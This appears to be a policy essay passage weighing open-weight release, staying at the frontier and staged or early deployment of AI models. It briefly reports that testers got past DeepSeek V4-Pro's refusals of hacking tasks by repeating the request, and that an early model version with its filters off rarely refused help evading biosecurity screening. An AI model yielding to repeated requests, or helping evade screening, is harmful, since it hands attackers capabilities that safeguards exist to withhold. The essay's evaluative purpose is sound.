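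The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't undo it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The remaining safeguards can be weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. On tasks that both models solved every time, it also cost just $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model. Low prices help defenders too, but defenders could already buy access to closed models, where criminals risk being noticed and banned.

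Open models can already attack real software. Publishing a security fix before users receive the update shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 study of such fixes in Firefox on its page *Open-weight models*. In that study, the open model GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

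### How much time a closed model buys

Keeping a model closed protects people only until somebody publishes an equivalent. Four estimates of how long that takes use different measures. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability. Mozilla uses METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only hacking.

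| What was compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Length of task, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to trail closed ones further in hacking than in general ability. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

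All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on Raschka's index, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

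AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems. Its value depends on how fast they work. Suppose open models trail by six months, and defenders need four months to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find. If the developer keeps the weights private, the defenders finish two months before open models catch up. If it publishes them at once, attackers have four months of unrestricted use before the fixes are done. If defenders need a year, attackers get six months when the weights are kept private and twelve when they are published.

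If the leading developer published its best model, it would give up the whole preparation period. Publishing a model no better than one people can already download would not shorten that period, and could still help researchers and small businesses. Open release therefore does little harm in the diffused scenario but could do great harm in the fast scenario, where the leader's model might be able to automate AI research.

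The case for publishing frontier weights depends mostly on two beliefs: that defenders can keep up with the attacks new models make possible, and that having too few people in control of AI is more dangerous than having too many. The first belief is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because companies can fix software in weeks, while vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute.

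Keeping a model closed may also delay others less in future. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AISI, 2026) tests whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology tools from limited public information. If agents get better at this, withholding a tool will give less protection when the developer has published how it works.

### Whether filtered training data makes publication safe

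A developer might avoid choosing between openness and safety by making sure the model never learns anything dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering harmful material out of language models' training data. Stephen Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even when people tried to train it further. It could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it, so filtering can't be the only defence.

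AISI's October 2026 result, that filtering works but may not last, comes from models that learn patterns in proteins instead of human language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins, such as predicting the effects of mutations, but stayed about as good at tasks involving other proteins. The loss was greatest for viruses that infect humans, and it increased with model size.

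Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the missing virus families, which restored the lost performance. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the largest took only about $80 of computing time on an advanced chip.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Restoring a protein model takes only the right set of sequences, whereas a language model might have to relearn a large body of knowledge. Filtering probably protects well against people who lack the missing data but poorly against those who have it, which would include a state laboratory and might include a skilled terrorist group.

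AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing their weights. The new result makes that a poor justification for protein models, unless the relevant data are hard to get. Filtering is also difficult to apply to hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to attack software as to repair it.

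### Staying at the frontier to influence it

Karnofsky argues for cautious companies because he believes others will build advanced AI anyway. If cautious developers have the most powerful systems, they can take the time to work on alignment when it matters most. If they drop out, the lead passes to people who take the risks less seriously, so he thinks slowing only the cautious companies would be worse than slowing nobody. He also expects a company at the frontier to find cheap safety measures that others copy.

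A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose a cautious company does a quarter of all frontier development, and poses half as much risk as the rivals who would otherwise do that work. Its presence reduces total risk by 12.5%. But it is also one more competitor, which may make everyone hurry. If the extra hurry raises total risk by a fraction r, the company does good only if

0.875 × (1 + r) < 1,

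which means that r must be less than about 14%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to measure r, since researchers can't observe the same industry without the company in it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks the race has become the larger effect. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with preparing the next model for release. He rejects the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China. He also rejects the claim that a company must get there first because only it would use the technology morally, which can be true of at most one company.

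Bengio also draws on his own career. For years he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that somebody else would solve them in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He suspects people at AI companies reason the same way. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to make their own work safe. Bengio concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources. He also has an interest in whether they leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design and wants to recruit these researchers.

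Some people who have worked at the companies share his diagnosis. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because falling behind hurts a company so much. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

Bengio also writes that leaders of AI companies, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, have often spoken about the risk but haven't done enough to address it. He says safety research has lost priority while the companies push towards AI that improves itself.

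The leaders of AI companies can be sincere in their warnings and still race each other if each trusts only their own company to be careful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that they gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts without ties to the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher.

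In the fast scenario, staying at the frontier could be extremely valuable, but only if a cautious company would slow down once it had a dangerous lead. Otherwise, it has only added a competitor to the scenario where competition is most dangerous. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the pauses of 2026 were short and followed embarrassing incidents. It is also thin, because no company has yet had a long, decisive lead.

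The stakes are lower in the other scenarios. In the gradual scenario, a company has years to spread its safety measures, and people can learn from small failures. In the state-directed scenario, a government might take over the company's models regardless of what its founders wanted. In the diffused scenario, one company's caution would have little effect.

Karnofsky's argument is about companies, while Bengio's advice is for individuals, so both could be partly right. Suppose an AI company has 50 people working on catastrophic risk and an outside evaluator has 20. If five people move from the company to the evaluator, as Benton moved to METR, the company loses a tenth of its team and the evaluator grows by a quarter. But if all 50 left, the company might carry on with nobody left to object. Bengio presumably hopes so many departures would slow it down. This seems more likely if capabilities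 researchers leave too, because a company can release a model without a safety team more easily than it can train a model without engineers.

### Releasing models early so that society can adapt

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually better models instead of developing a very powerful one in private before releasing it. Users find faults that testers missed, and schools, employers and governments can adjust to each model before the next one arrives.

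Bengio's own experience supports part of this argument. He knew the technology as well as anyone, yet he realised how far it had advanced only when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he then turned to reducing its risks. More recently, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured. These jumps led to international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encouraged organisations to improve their basic defences and use AI to help. A forecast would have been much less likely to persuade those organisations.

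ChatGPT is also the best evidence against early release. It attracted far more money and competitors than any research paper had, which probably sped up the development of dangerous models. Karnofsky argued in early 2023 that, by default, the fewer impressive demonstrations and breakthrough papers a company puts out, the better. He worried that hype gives people a distorted picture of AI. He also doubted that society could adapt to dangers as they appeared, because he expected powerful AI to improve quickly.

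Whether early release helps depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people adapt. If a new model appears every six months and a hospital needs three months to protect itself against the model's new abilities, each release leaves the hospital better prepared. If the hospital needs a year, it falls further behind with every model. Early release therefore suits the gradual scenario best. In the diffused scenario, it may also help rivals, who can distil each new model.

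Holding models back can also be dangerous, because a company's private models may get far ahead of anything the public knows about. Mozilla's estimates imply that the length of task closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, after a year without a release, a company's best private model would handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as its last public model could (2^(12/5.5)). If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the private model would handle tasks 64 times as long after six months.

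Such a gap makes internal deployment more dangerous. If the company then released its best model, or thieves stole it, everyone else would face the whole advance at once.

Opponents of early release would answer that a company shouldn't build the more powerful model at all. That would avoid both dangers. Both remain if the company only delays the release, because it continues to improve its models and rivals who suspect that it has something better may hurry anyway. Keeping a model private reduces risk only if the company uses the time to make the model safer or to prepare others for it.

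### Making these practices less dependent on the future

*Staged release* gives a developer some of the benefits of openness while it can still correct mistakes. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- **26 October:** SecureBio received access to the model.
- **30 October:** It reported that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused to help people evade biosecurity screening.
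- **6 November:** OpenAI supplied updated versions. With the filters off, the new one refused every such request.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released the model to the public.

Versions with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so the fault might not have mattered for customers using the model through OpenAI. It would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had published the weights, because the filters run on the company's computers and wouldn't have come with the model. Three weeks is a short time for testing, but it was long enough to fix a fault that a developer can't correct in copies people have already downloaded.

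A developer that wants to publish its weights could add more stages by selling access first, giving outside auditors full access to the model, and publishing only when people can already download something about as capable. With open models four to seven months behind, this would usually mean waiting less than a year. Researchers and small businesses would still get most of the benefits, and the release would add little to the danger. In 2025 AISI named full-access audits and careful selection of training data as two of the most important techniques for managing open models. However, if another company carelessly publishes a dangerous model, the waiting rule allows everyone else to follow.

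Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users. This would suit researchers who can't wait. But if 500 verified users each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Sharing weights this way is therefore reasonable only if a leak would be tolerable. For more dangerous models, researchers could work on the developer's computers.

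*Outside limits on racing* would make it safer for cautious companies to stay at the frontier. In the earlier calculation, the company did more good than harm only if the extra hurry it caused raised total risk by less than 14%. If a binding limit on development prevented half of that increase, the company could do more good than harm even if its presence would otherwise raise risk by up to about 29%. Its safety measures would still spread as before. Limits would also reduce the need to guess what a company would do with a long lead.

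In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator. In their letter, they also asked for security breaches involving AI to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Bengio doubts that governments will regulate enough in time, even though the companies are asking them to. A company that says it competes only to make AI safer should at least support limits that would bind it too. Karnofsky suggests asking of any supposedly public-spirited decision whether a company that only wanted commercial success would have made it. Supporting a law that would slow its own best product distinguishes a cautious company from a purely commercial one in a way that building a better model does not.

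Until such limits exist, a company can state in advance what evidence would show that its strategy is failing, such as rivals ignoring its safety measures for two years while its own releases speed up. Employees can privately decide now which broken promise would make them resign, so that they are less likely to find excuses to stay later.

*Separating information from access* helps with the choice between releasing a model early and holding it back. People can prepare for a new ability they know about, even if they can't use it yet. A company could report its best internal results to a government and to outside evaluators, give the model first to people who defend hospitals and power grids, and sell it more widely once these groups have had time to act. This gives much of the warning that a release would, with less of the excitement that attracts new competitors.

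To keep its reports up to date with progress, a company could promise to send one whenever its best internal model can handle tasks twice as long as its best public model can. At the present pace, a company that released nothing new would have to report after about five and a half months. If AI began to automate the company's research and the length of tasks its models could handle doubled every month, it would have to report after one month.
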